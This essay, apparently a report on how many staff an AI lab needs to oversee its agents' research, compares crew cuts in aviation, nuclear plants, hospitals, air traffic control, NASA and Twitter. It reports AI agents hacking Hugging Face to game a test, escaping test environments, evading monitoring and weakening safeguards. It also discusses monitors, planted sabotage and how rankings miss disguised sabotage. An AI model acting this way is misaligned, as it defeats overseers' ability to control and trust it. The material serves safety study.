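Some of the evidence favoured having a third crew member. Two-person crews seem to have filed more voluntary reports of straying from their assigned altitude. The third crew member was also the first to spot the other aircraft in 37% of the near-collisions that three-person crews reported and had seen coming in time to react. But near-collisions were no more common with two-person crews, and McLucas and colleagues gave the voluntary reports little weight because nobody had verified them.

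They thought that a third person was the wrong remedy for an overloaded crew, and recommended keeping distractions such as passenger problems out of the cockpit. Two-pilot cockpits have since become standard, and fatal accident rates have fallen substantially. Smaller crews plainly didn't prevent this improvement, but nobody can credit them with it, because collision-warning systems, better engines and better training arrived in the same decades.

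### One pilot at the controls while the other sleeps

Manufacturers have since proposed a further cut. On long flights, one pilot would fly the cruise alone for two hours or more while the other slept, so that an airline could do without relief pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The researchers reviewed earlier work, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in two flight simulators.

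*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that nobody could currently show that flying with one pilot at the controls is as safe as flying with two. Much of the difficulty is in replacing what a second pilot does without being asked. In an older simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. No available sensor detects as wide a range of signs as a colleague does, such as sweating, closing eyes or an odd answer to a question. The second pilot also checks decisions. In one simulator session, the lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together.

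A sleeping pilot is also a poor backup when help is needed quickly. Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure suddenly at 35,000 feet, the sleeper has perhaps 15 to 30 seconds to wake, understand what has happened and put on a mask. The pilot at the controls may be tired too. In one experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the period when one pilot flew alone.

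The study does not show that having one pilot fly while the other rests is dangerous. One experiment had few participants, and crews who had cut short a stretch of solo flying handled an engine fire as well as crews who had not, although the resting pilot in that test was already awake and in the cockpit. Manufacturers had also withheld details of the systems they planned to install. Under European rules, however, this uncertainty counts against reducing the crew. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before going further.

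### Reactor control rooms

American nuclear regulators at first required larger crews. Before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the rules required one operator at a reactor's controls and a senior operator on site or on call. In 1983 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raised the minimums, according to its *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026). A plant with one running reactor needs two senior operators and two operators on every shift.

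The NRC had already added another person, the shift technical advisor, who had a technical education and would assess an emergency independently and advise the supervisor without touching the controls. The NRC meant the post to be temporary. According to *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (Doane, 2021), every operating power reactor in the country still had one four decades later, although many plants had given the role to one of the senior operators.

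NuScale Power, which designs small reactors, asked to use far fewer operators than usual. Its plant would run up to 12 reactors from one control room, and the standard rule would have required a licensed operator at the controls of each. The company first proposed six operators for the whole plant. In August 2016, two crews went through three difficult simulated emergencies, and the NRC audited one of the two weeks of testing, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023) wrote the six-operator crew into law.

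By then the company had also won approval for a crew of three with no technical advisor. The NRC's evaluation, reprinted in NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021), describes three new simulator scenarios. One involved damage to a reactor core, one added trouble on a second reactor, and one affected all the reactors at once. The operators finished every task satisfactorily except one administrative task, which they had put aside for something more urgent.

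The test had weaknesses. The operators had taken part in earlier tests and then had 30 more hours of simulator training. All three also began each scenario in the control room, though the plan allows one of them to be elsewhere on the site. The NRC staff accepted this because operators have so little to do in this design. Doane explains that automatic systems put each reactor into a safe state for at least 72 hours without human action. Even in accidents beyond those the plant must be designed to withstand, only two human actions matter much, and one person can do both from the control room. If something happens that no procedure covers, the crew has time to telephone an engineer.

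So the case for a three-person crew depends on claims about the reactor, and those claims can be wrong. When the NRC certified the design in 2023, it left open whether oscillating water flow could damage the steam generator tubes and disturb the cooling the design relies on. Its approval of a three-person crew also depended on operators having little to do. There is no accident record to check these claims against, because the NRC approved the plan before any plant of this design had operated.

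Since March 2026, a new nuclear licensing route has let any applicant propose its own minimum crew, which the NRC must approve. If a plant relies on operators in an accident, eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires the applicant to support the proposed number with studies of how people would do the work. Every applicant must also explain how the crew will reach someone with engineering expertise in situations that procedures and training don't cover.

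### Nurses and patient deaths

Hospitals provide the best data, because there are many of them and they record deaths. In *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (2002), Linda Aiken and colleagues linked a survey of about 10,000 nurses to the records of 232,342 surgical patients at 168 hospitals in Pennsylvania. For each additional patient in the average nurse's care, the odds that a patient died within 30 days of admission rose by 7%, as did the odds of death among patients who had developed complications. The second measure is more relevant to whether staff notice problems, since a nurse who checks on patients often is more likely to see one begin to decline.

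Each additional patient per nurse multiplies the odds of death by 1.07, so going from four patients per nurse to eight makes the odds 31% higher. Among patients with a death rate of about 2%, that is roughly five extra deaths per 1,000.

Aiken and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were and each hospital's size, teaching role and technology. But they compared different hospitals at a single point in time, and a hospital that hires plenty of nurses may be better run in other ways. Studying laws that force hospitals to hire more nurses is a fairer test.

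California's law took effect in 2004 and soon limited nurses on general wards to five patients each. Andrew Cook, Martin Gaynor and colleagues (2012) found that hospitals below the standard added nurses, but that neither of the two patient safety measures in the study improved. In 2016, Queensland, Australia, set a limit on certain wards of four patients per nurse by day and seven by night. Matthew McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021) compared 27 hospitals that had to comply with 28 that did not. The odds of death fell by 11% in the hospitals that had to comply and did not change significantly in the others. The hospitals weren't randomly assigned, but each was compared with its own earlier results, which removes many of the objections to the Pennsylvania study.

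The California result is puzzling and should lower confidence in the exact figure of 7%, but on balance the evidence favours a real effect. Differences between ward nursing and cockpits would explain it. Unlike in cockpits, no machine had taken over the monitoring when a nurse went from four patients to eight.

### One controller on a night shift

On the night of 1 July 2002, two controllers were on duty in Zurich for Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company. One had gone to rest, a common practice when traffic was light that managers had tolerated for years. The other, Peter Nielsen, was working two screens and helping a delayed airliner land at Friedrichshafen. Meanwhile, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing 757 were approaching each other at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany.

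Technicians doing maintenance that night had switched off the visual warning that would have alerted Nielsen to a conflict. They had also switched off the main telephone lines, and the backup line had a fault. Controllers at Karlsruhe, across the border, saw the danger about two minutes ahead and tried repeatedly to call Zurich, but couldn't get through. Nielsen noticed 43 seconds before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Their onboard collision-avoidance system was telling them to climb, while the cargo crew's told them to descend. Both aircraft descended, and all 71 people aboard died.

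The German accident investigators listed the missing second controller among the underlying causes. Nobody can say how much this contributed, because the dead telephones and contradictory instructions also played a part, but a rested colleague at the second screen would probably have seen the two aircraft earlier. The case is useful because the safeguards failed together. Zurich could manage with one controller on an ordinary night because the alarm and neighbouring control centres provided backup, and maintenance that evening removed both. Management had never tested whether a lone controller could cope under those conditions, whereas the NRC later required NuScale to test its crews under the most demanding conditions.

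### The shuttle workforce

NASA cut the workforce of its space shuttle programme, including contractors, by 42%, from about 30,000 in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002. It handed much of the daily work to a single contractor and kept fewer of its own people to check it. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had knocked a hole in its left wing during launch.

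In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed years of tight budgets among the organisational causes, along with schedule pressure and NASA's habit of treating an experimental vehicle as routine. It also described how little expertise remained in places. The engineer who ran the computer model of the foam strike had used it only twice before, and the contractor had just moved the work away from the office with the most experience of it. The model was based on tests with debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam.

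The cuts may have mattered less than this suggests. Foam had been falling off since the first shuttle flight, when the programme had plenty of people. After the loss of Challenger on the 25th flight, 87 missions landed safely before the loss of Columbia, many of them during the cuts. Some engineers worried about Columbia's wing and asked for pictures of it from orbit, but managers turned them down. Two losses in 113 flights are too few for a statistical test to separate the effect of the workforce from everything else. The board's case rests on tracing how decisions were made, and it is persuasive about the foam analysis in particular.

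### Twitter after the layoffs

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022 and soon dismissed well over half its staff. The site kept running, despite many engineers' predictions that it would collapse, but it broke more than once. In March 2023, a small change to the system that feeds data to outside programs temporarily broke links and images across the site. The newsletter Platformer reported that the company had only one reliability engineer left on that project.

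Harm to users is harder to see from outside, and most of what the public knows comes from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a regulator that legally required the company to answer questions. Its January 2024 report covers the period up to May 2023. Trust and safety staff, who deal with abuse on the platform, fell by 30%, from 4,062 to 2,849. Among them, engineers fell by 80%, from 279 to 55, and directly employed moderators by 52%, from 107 to 51. The company took 20% longer to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75% longer to respond to reports of hateful direct messages.

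The company supplied these figures itself, and it made other changes in those months, such as letting more than 6,000 banned Australian accounts return, which may have given the remaining moderators more to do. Even so, one would expect replies to slow when a company cuts the people who answer reports and most of the engineers who build their tools. Slow replies also put less pressure on a company than an outage does, because an outage brings complaints within minutes, while a delayed abuse report mainly affects the person who sent it.

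### What the harmless cuts had in common

Four conditions go some way towards explaining which cuts did measurable harm.

| Case | Had automation matured? | Was the task well understood? | Was there time to recover? | Did an outsider approve first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit, three to two | Yes | Yes | In cruise, less near the ground | Yes | No measurable harm |
| One pilot in cruise | Not for watching the pilot | Yes | Sometimes seconds | EASA is not convinced | Not allowed |
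| NuScale control room | By design | Mostly | 72 hours | Yes | Passed simulator tests |
| More patients per nurse | No | Partly | Minutes to hours | Usually not | More deaths in most studies |
| One controller at Zurich | Switched off that night | Yes | 43 seconds | No | 71 deaths |
| Shuttle programme | No | No | Little | No | Cuts probably contributed |
| Twitter | Partly | Changing | Yes, for outages | No | Slower response to abuse |

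Seven cases can't show which condition matters most, and some don't fit the conditions neatly. Crew-related airliner accidents happen mostly at take-off and landing, when pilots have little time, yet two-person crews did no worse. The Zurich controllers' task was thoroughly familiar, but that didn't prevent an accident. Outside approval may also matter less than the work required to get it. NuScale had to find out in advance which emergencies its crew could handle.

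These cuts were also smaller than the example lab's 95%. Eliminating the flight engineer reduced the cockpit crew by a third, and even Twitter's cut to its safety engineers was 80%.

An AI lab has powerful automation, but it hardly meets the condition that the automation be mature. The DC-9-80's systems stayed largely the same once the FAA had approved them, whereas labs replace their agents with new models every few months, and a new model can fail in ways the last one did not. A lab could still reasonably hand over narrow jobs to agents, such as running a fixed set of tests, where it can compare each new agent's results with known answers.

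Frontier AI research is even further from qualifying, because it consists of doing things nobody has done before, and the people who might cut a lab's staff can't list the emergencies that the remaining staff will face. The Columbia board's complaint about treating an experimental vehicle as routine would apply even more strongly to a lab that based its staffing on what last year's training runs had needed.

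Some mistakes at an AI lab are easier to reverse than others. Staff can stop a suspicious training run with little loss, but they can't recall model weights that a thief has copied or undo an attack by an agent that has escaped its test environment. It would therefore make sense for a lab to cut staff first where errors are reversible, and last in security and the testing of new models.

Frontier labs can cut staff without approval from an outside body, although some people have proposed requiring it. A lab's managers judge for themselves whether the remaining staff are enough, much as Skyguide's managers did.

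### Should AI labs run like nuclear plants?

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should learn from nuclear power (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that this no longer works as AI grows more capable. Part of his evidence was that the company failed to stop its own AI from going rogue during testing. Nuclear plants use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Robinson wrote that AI companies don't know how to do this, but that other people do.

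OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. The public would have to trust the company's own judgment on the last of these, and Robinson no longer trusted it.

The best objection to the comparison is that engineers understand the physics of a reactor well enough to list the ways it can fail, work out what operators must do in each case, and design systems that shut it down safely. The NRC could accept three operators at NuScale because it could check such a list. No lab can write one for a model that doesn't exist yet, and nobody has found an equivalent of the 72-hour safe state. Researchers also learn what a new model does by trial and error. On this view, nuclear procedures would slow a lab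 down without making it much safer, because they would cover only the failures that somebody had already imagined.

The objection is right about the procedures, and it rules out copying the NRC's numbers. But it is a poor argument for small crews. The NRC let NuScale drop its technical advisor because the reactor required so little operator action, and it kept the advisor at older plants, where operators have more to do and less time to do it. An AI lab is more like the older plants. If its staff can't predict what will go wrong, they have a greater need for someone with no assigned task who can work out what a strange result means.

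Nuclear power also adopted many of its precautions late, since minimum crews and the technical advisor both came after Three Mile Island. NuScale had to test its smaller crew in the hardest situations it could devise, with the regulator watching, before it received permission to run with three people. A lab that wanted to halve the team overseeing its agents could do the same now, trying the smaller team in a difficult week before dismissing anyone.

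## How much AI-produced research a small staff can check

People at an AI lab have to check agents that produce new code, experiments and conclusions every hour, whereas a reactor operator watches a plant that changes slowly. The amount to check therefore grows with the agents' output, not with the number of staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines a lab's oversight of its research as the extent to which people understand the research process and use that understanding to control it, for instance by reviewing agents' work for errors.

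Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is how much the lab could provide with its staff's expertise, hours and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is how much the lab actually provides, which may be less than its capacity because checking costs money and people sometimes neglect it. The oversight gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved.

Chan and colleagues give reasons why automation could widen the gap between how much checking AI research needs and how much staff can do. Agents produce more work per week than people do, and may make more errors or find ways to score well without doing what was asked. If AI progress speeds up, each decision also matters more, since the next model may be a bigger jump in capability. Staff may also be able to check less, because agents' results may be hard to follow, people who no longer write the code lose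 the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes in it, and a company that needs fewer researchers may employ fewer.

They also list reasons why the gap could narrow. Agents take over routine work, which gives people more time for checking. Agents leave detailed logs, often including their reasoning, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not tolerate. Software may become able to do some of the checking with few resources, and better agents may make fewer errors.

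The argument about freed time depends on what the lab does with its staff. The example lab no longer has the 950 people whose hours were freed, so it can't use that time for other work. A lab that keeps everyone may still spend the time making models more capable, which Chan and colleagues note would add to the demand. A staff cut weakens logging and monitoring less, but only if software reads most of the logs.

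### Ten weeks of reading every week

Suppose a lab cuts its staff from 1,000 people to 50, and that before the cuts, reading everything its AI agents wrote would have taken half of each person's 40-hour week, or 20,000 hours in all. If the output stays the same, each remaining person faces 400 hours of reading a week. Together they could read a tenth of the output if they did nothing else, or a twentieth if they kept half their time for other work.

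These assumptions are generous. The agents would produce more text after taking over the work of the people who left. Even with Anthropic at its full size, its agents already produce enough text each week to take 424 hours to read for each engineer and researcher. At that rate, the agents of a 1,000-person lab would produce 424,000 hours of reading a week, and 50 people could read less than half of one per cent of it.

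A lab could reasonably stop reading AI-produced research first on tasks with a reliable automatic test. Chan and colleagues compare automation to high-level programming languages, which let people write more complex software than they could in the processor's own instructions. Compilers now produce those instructions, and hardly any programmer reads them. An optimist could conclude that nobody needs to read AI-produced research either, but the comparison only works for tasks with such a test, because compilers rarely make mistakes and do a narrow, well-specified job, whereas research agents make judgments.

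### Choosing which tenth to read

Random sampling works well for common faults. Suppose the agents produce 10,000 pieces of work a week and the staff read a random 1,000. If 5% of the pieces contain a bug, the sample will include about 50 of those. That is enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 1.3 percentage points and to see which mistakes recur. If the staff then fix the cause, such as a misleading instruction, the work they don't read improves too.

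Sampling is a poor way to find a single disastrous piece of research, such as a backdoor in the training code. If the staff read a random tenth of 10,000 pieces, they have a 90% chance of missing it. A clean sample doesn't rule out more widespread problems either. Even if 28 of the pieces were seriously faulty, the sample would miss all 28 about one time in twenty.

If staff can read only a tenth of the week's research, ranking it by risk can help them catch many of the faults they would otherwise miss. People could read anything that touches security settings, model weights or the monitoring system, while software scores the rest. If ten of the week's pieces are seriously faulty and the ranking places eight of them in the tenth that people read, only software would check the other two.

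The readers still have to recognise them, and people are worse at finding things that are rarely there. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for particular objects, much as baggage screeners do. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If the lab's reviewers also miss 30%, the results are roughly these:

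| What people read | Serious faults in it, out of 10 | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 7 |
| A random tenth | 1 | 0.7 |
| The riskiest tenth, with a good ranking | 8 | 5.6 |
| The riskiest tenth, when the ranking treats this kind of fault as safe | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a common-cause failure. It could easily happen if the ranking software is a copy of the model that did the work, or if an agent deliberately makes sabotage look routine. Reserving 200 of the 1,000 readings for pieces chosen at random gives some protection. If the ranking misses a fault that affects one piece in a hundred, the random picks have an 87% chance of including an example. If only one of the 10,000 pieces has the fault, the chance is 2%.

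### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

How much checking a lab needs also depends on how often its agents get stuck or go wrong. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, estimated how often they finish research tasks with nobody stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
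|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise in the success rate since March doesn't measure the agents' improvement alone.

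Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, overstates the agents' failures by counting the other 75% of the serving-code tasks as failed. That 75% also includes tasks that an agent finished after a person helped. In an earlier report under the same title, published in September, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. So the person who delegated a task often catches the agent's mistakes.

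That works while there are enough such people. If the example lab gives its agents 1,000 two-to-four-hour tasks a day, about 540 will fail or need help. Each person would deal with roughly one every other day on a staff of 1,000, but about eleven a day on a staff of 50.

Failures that look like successes are harder to count than obvious ones. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Bad serving code often visibly fails to run, but when an agent overlooks an odd pattern in a training run, it leaves only a report that all is well. The 79% for monitoring is therefore less reassuring than it seems, since a missed problem may not show up until much later, if at all.

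Errors in research can spread to later work. On 6 October OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and many of these results came with computer-checkable versions. In AI research, though, a mistaken conclusion about which training method works best could feed into dozens of later experiments before anyone tested it again.

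The volume of AI work is growing quickly. In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday. In October the figure was 5.7 per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI text in June 2026 as in November 2025.

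OpenAI has increased its checking capacity too. By its own rough tally, its researchers' work on safety and alignment rose 77% from January through September, the largest absolute rise of any research area it tracked. But the company attributed this to new hires, staff who moved from other work and the aftermath of a serious incident in July, and did not credit time freed by agents.

A lab's researchers may not see a smaller staff as much of a loss. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. This is strong evidence that they find agents useful, but weaker evidence about safety, because someone weighing agents against colleagues probably thinks first about getting work done. Researchers are already losing some contact with colleagues. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help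 researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Each visit had also given a second person a chance to look at the experiment.

### How well people catch AI errors

Reviewers miss mistakes even in work they do read. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes, along with a chatbot's advice, which they were free to ignore. For half the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73% on average, against 85% for the physicians whose advice was sound. All 44 had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output.

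The study was small, and diagnosing patients differs from checking experiments. But the physicians had more than twelve minutes per case, much more time than staff have in the example lab. The nursing studies suggest that overload makes things worse.

Careful checking also takes longer than people think. Joel Becker and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation group METR, studied 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks in software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. When allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025, the programmers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and took 19% longer, yet afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Agents have improved a lot since, so the slowdown is out of date. But a manager who sets the size of a review team by asking reviewers how they are coping could still be misled by the same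 kind of misjudgment.

Human reviewers seem to add most when software has already narrowed the search. Neil Kale and colleagues (2025) had AI monitors examine records of AI agents at work, including some agents that had secretly carried out a harmful side task. Sending only the flagged cases to human reviewers raised the share of sabotage caught by about 15%, with the false alarm rate held at 1%. This supports ranking cases by risk, although reviewers who see only flagged cases cannot catch sabotage the monitor missed.

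### Tens of thousands of incidents

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to do better on a cybersecurity test. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Ten days later, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

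Agents had bypassed guardrails, escaped from closed test environments, hijacked websites and tried to avoid monitoring. The total number of incidents includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour as well as real-world events. Most are not known to have done any harm. The total can also be large even if the rate is low, because the companies make hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs in experiments where it could not complete the task any other way.

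Someone still has to work out which cases matter. If 30,000 cases each took an hour to assess, 1,000 people could finish in less than a week, while 50 people would need fifteen weeks. OpenAI has thousands of employees, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said its review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

Mills gives no breakdown by company, and none between incidents that people noticed and incidents that software flagged. The second breakdown would be particularly useful here. If software found nearly all of them, a small staff would learn of almost as many and mainly struggle to investigate them, whereas if curious employees found the worst ones, a smaller staff would miss some. Flagging software can also become less effective. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

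A lab that cannot keep up with checking could also produce less research to check. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service its training runs used and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it put further restrictions on Astra, its most capable model. Over the following week, the computing power going to that class of model fell by 59%, but researchers moved work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Slowing one project therefore reduces the total amount to check only if the lab leaves some of the freed computing power idle or uses it for checking.

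### Measuring whether the staff is large enough

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, several of which bear directly on staffing. One is for companies to record how they detected each attempt by an AI system to subvert their research, which would show how much they rely on people.

Headcount by team and seniority is among the easiest measures to collect, since companies already have the records. A fall would be a sign of shrinking capacity to check work, but a steady headcount is little reassurance, because the agents' output may be growing quickly. Software that tracks researchers' time could show how many hours they spend reviewing agents' work, but not how carefully they read it, and staff may object to the surveillance.

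Defect records are more informative and harder to keep. A lab would randomly sample agents' code, analyses and training-run logs, and note who reviewed each one, how closely, and what defects they found and when. If lightly reviewed code had as few serious defects as closely reviewed code of the same kind, the lab could safely review less of it. But the records include only defects that someone has found, so a lab that dismissed most of its staff might record fewer defects simply because fewer people were looking.

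Planting faults avoids this problem. In another proposed measure, a company instructs an AI system to sabotage work in a copy of its research environment and counts how often its usual checks catch the sabotage. A lab could run that exercise with 1,000 people available and again with 50. Managers would have to keep the test secret from the reviewers, who would otherwise look harder than usual.

Finally, a company can list which actions its agents may take without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. Chan and colleagues warn that practice may differ from the list, because approvals become a formality and managers grant exceptions. The number of staff also limits how many requests people can properly consider. If each of the 50 people at the example lab spent five hours a week on approvals, at fifteen minutes each, they could consider 1,000 requests a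 week. If agents made more requests than that, they would have to wait, or people would have to approve requests they hadn't read.

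## Knowledge of the systems held by a few people

An engineer can check an agent's work carefully and still not know how it will affect the lab's other systems. Suppose an agent shortens the logs of a training run to save storage. The new code is correct and passes its tests, and a reviewer approves it. But the program that detects tampering relied on a log entry that the agent removed. To notice the problem, the reviewer would have to know how the two systems fit together.

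The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that this kind of knowledge is the main product of programming. People who build a program learn why it is designed the way it is and how to change it without breaking it, and documents record only part of that. No one person has to know everything. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, points out that software development has always depended on a team collectively understanding enough. If a team keeps shrinking, its remaining members may at some point no longer understand enough between them.

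### The truck factor

The truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project without enough knowledge to continue. The name comes from a joke about developers being hit by a truck. In 1994 a user of the programming language Python posted a fictitious death notice for its creator, Guido van Rossum, to the language's mailing list, after people at a meeting had objected to adopting a language that depended on one person.

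Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimate the number from records of who changed which file. They give each developer a score for each file:

3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes that developer made, and AC is the number made by everyone else. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the file's highest score. Suppose Ana created a file and changed it 10 times, Ben changed it 20 times, and Cleo changed it twice. Their scores are 5.02, 5.75 and 2.52, so Ana and Ben are authors and Cleo is not.

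The algorithm then removes the author with the most files, and repeats this until the remaining authors cover less than half of the files. The number of people removed is the truck factor. In a project of 100 files, for example, Ana might be the only author of 40, Ben of 30, Cleo of 20 and Dev of 10. Removing Ana leaves 60% of the files covered, and removing Ben as well leaves 30%, so the truck factor is two. If Ben and Cleo both became authors of Ana's files too, the truck factor would rise to three without any new staff.

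A project's truck factor is the number of developers it would have to lose before it was in serious trouble. Of 133 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, 45 had a truck factor of one and 42 had a truck factor of two. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57. When Avelino and colleagues asked developers whether losing these people would mean trouble, they agreed at least partly in 53% of the usable answers. Most of those who disagreed and gave a reason said that others could take over. The method gives every file equal weight, which can badly distort the result. Homebrew, a tool for installing software, scored 250 when the count included installation recipes from its thousands of contributors, and two without them.

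*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) found that 315 of 1,932 popular projects had lost all their key developers at least once, counting developers as gone after a year without a change. New key developers revived 128 of the 315, or 41%. Most of these revivals took only one person, who usually took over within a year. Having more developers did not seem to help, since the projects that survived had slightly fewer. Some departures are temporary. *Myth* (2024), a paper on the loss of core developers, cites a study in which those who abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of returning.

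A lab might do better than these open-source projects because it can pay someone to take over. But about half of the surveyed developers who rescued a project did so because they used the software, whose code was public. A frontier lab keeps its training code secret, so at first only its remaining staff can take over.

Suppose the example lab runs 200 systems, and five people understand each one before the cuts. If managers choose the remaining 50 people to cover as many systems as possible, 50 systems keep one expert each and 150 have none. Each person would have to learn three more to cover the rest. If 10% of the staff then left in a year, 20 systems would lose the only person who understood them. With two experts per system, the same departures would leave about two systems without an expert, but each person would have to understand eight.

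### When the author did not write the code

The algorithm is based on the assumption that whoever wrote a file understands it. Wheeler (2026) argues in *The Substrate Collapse* that AI has broken this link. Before, a person generally had to write code to get it into a project, and usually came to understand some of it by writing it. Now an agent writes a module and a person merges it, and the record can look the same whether that person reviewed it carefully or not at all. Someone who merged 400 agent-written files last month might appear to be the lab's leading expert.

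One possible remedy is to subtract the AI's share of the code. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, Cury and Avelino (2025) used ChatGPT conversations linked in public code to estimate that developers had copied 39% of that code from ChatGPT. They then recalculated the truck factors of 24 large projects without crediting developers for 39% of the lines added in 10% to 50% of the files. Of the 120 results, 86 fell, typically by two people, and one rose.

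Wheeler thinks no such correction can work, because the record doesn't show whether the person understood the code. Someone may know a module thoroughly without having changed a line of it. That is a good objection to relying on the truck factor, but Wheeler goes too far in calling the number meaningless. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 people write one short program by hand and another with an AI chatbot, then look for faults that the researchers had planted. The participants found 88.5% of the faults in the code they had written themselves, 80% in the code they had produced with AI, and 66.9% in code they had never seen.

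So people who produce code with AI know it better than a stranger would. But these programs were tiny, and the participants looked for the faults in the same session. Ten of them said they had checked the AI's code only superficially. An engineer who directs several agents all day probably remembers much less of the code.

Wheeler proposes testing the prediction that staff who understand an AI-built system poorly will take longer to fix it in an unfamiliar emergency, even when its truck factor is high. Nobody can run this test yet, because there is no good measure of how well a whole team understands a whole system.

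### How understanding decays

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people keep a skill by practising it, and automation removes the practice while leaving them the unusual cases, which need more skill than the routine ones. Bainbridge warned that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running plants by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience.

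*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how AI help affects people learning a new tool. In the experiment, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. A random half could consult a chatbot able to write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The chatbot group scored about four points lower out of 27 and had not done the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI had met more errors and had to solve them on their own.

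The scores also varied with how people used the chatbot:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check errors | 4 | 24% |

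These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who learn better may have been the ones who asked more questions. The experiment also measured learning over half an hour, not how quickly an expert forgets a system after years of work on it. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a greater loss than chatbots, because people don't have to think as much about what to ask. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says in its summary of the trial that people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI.

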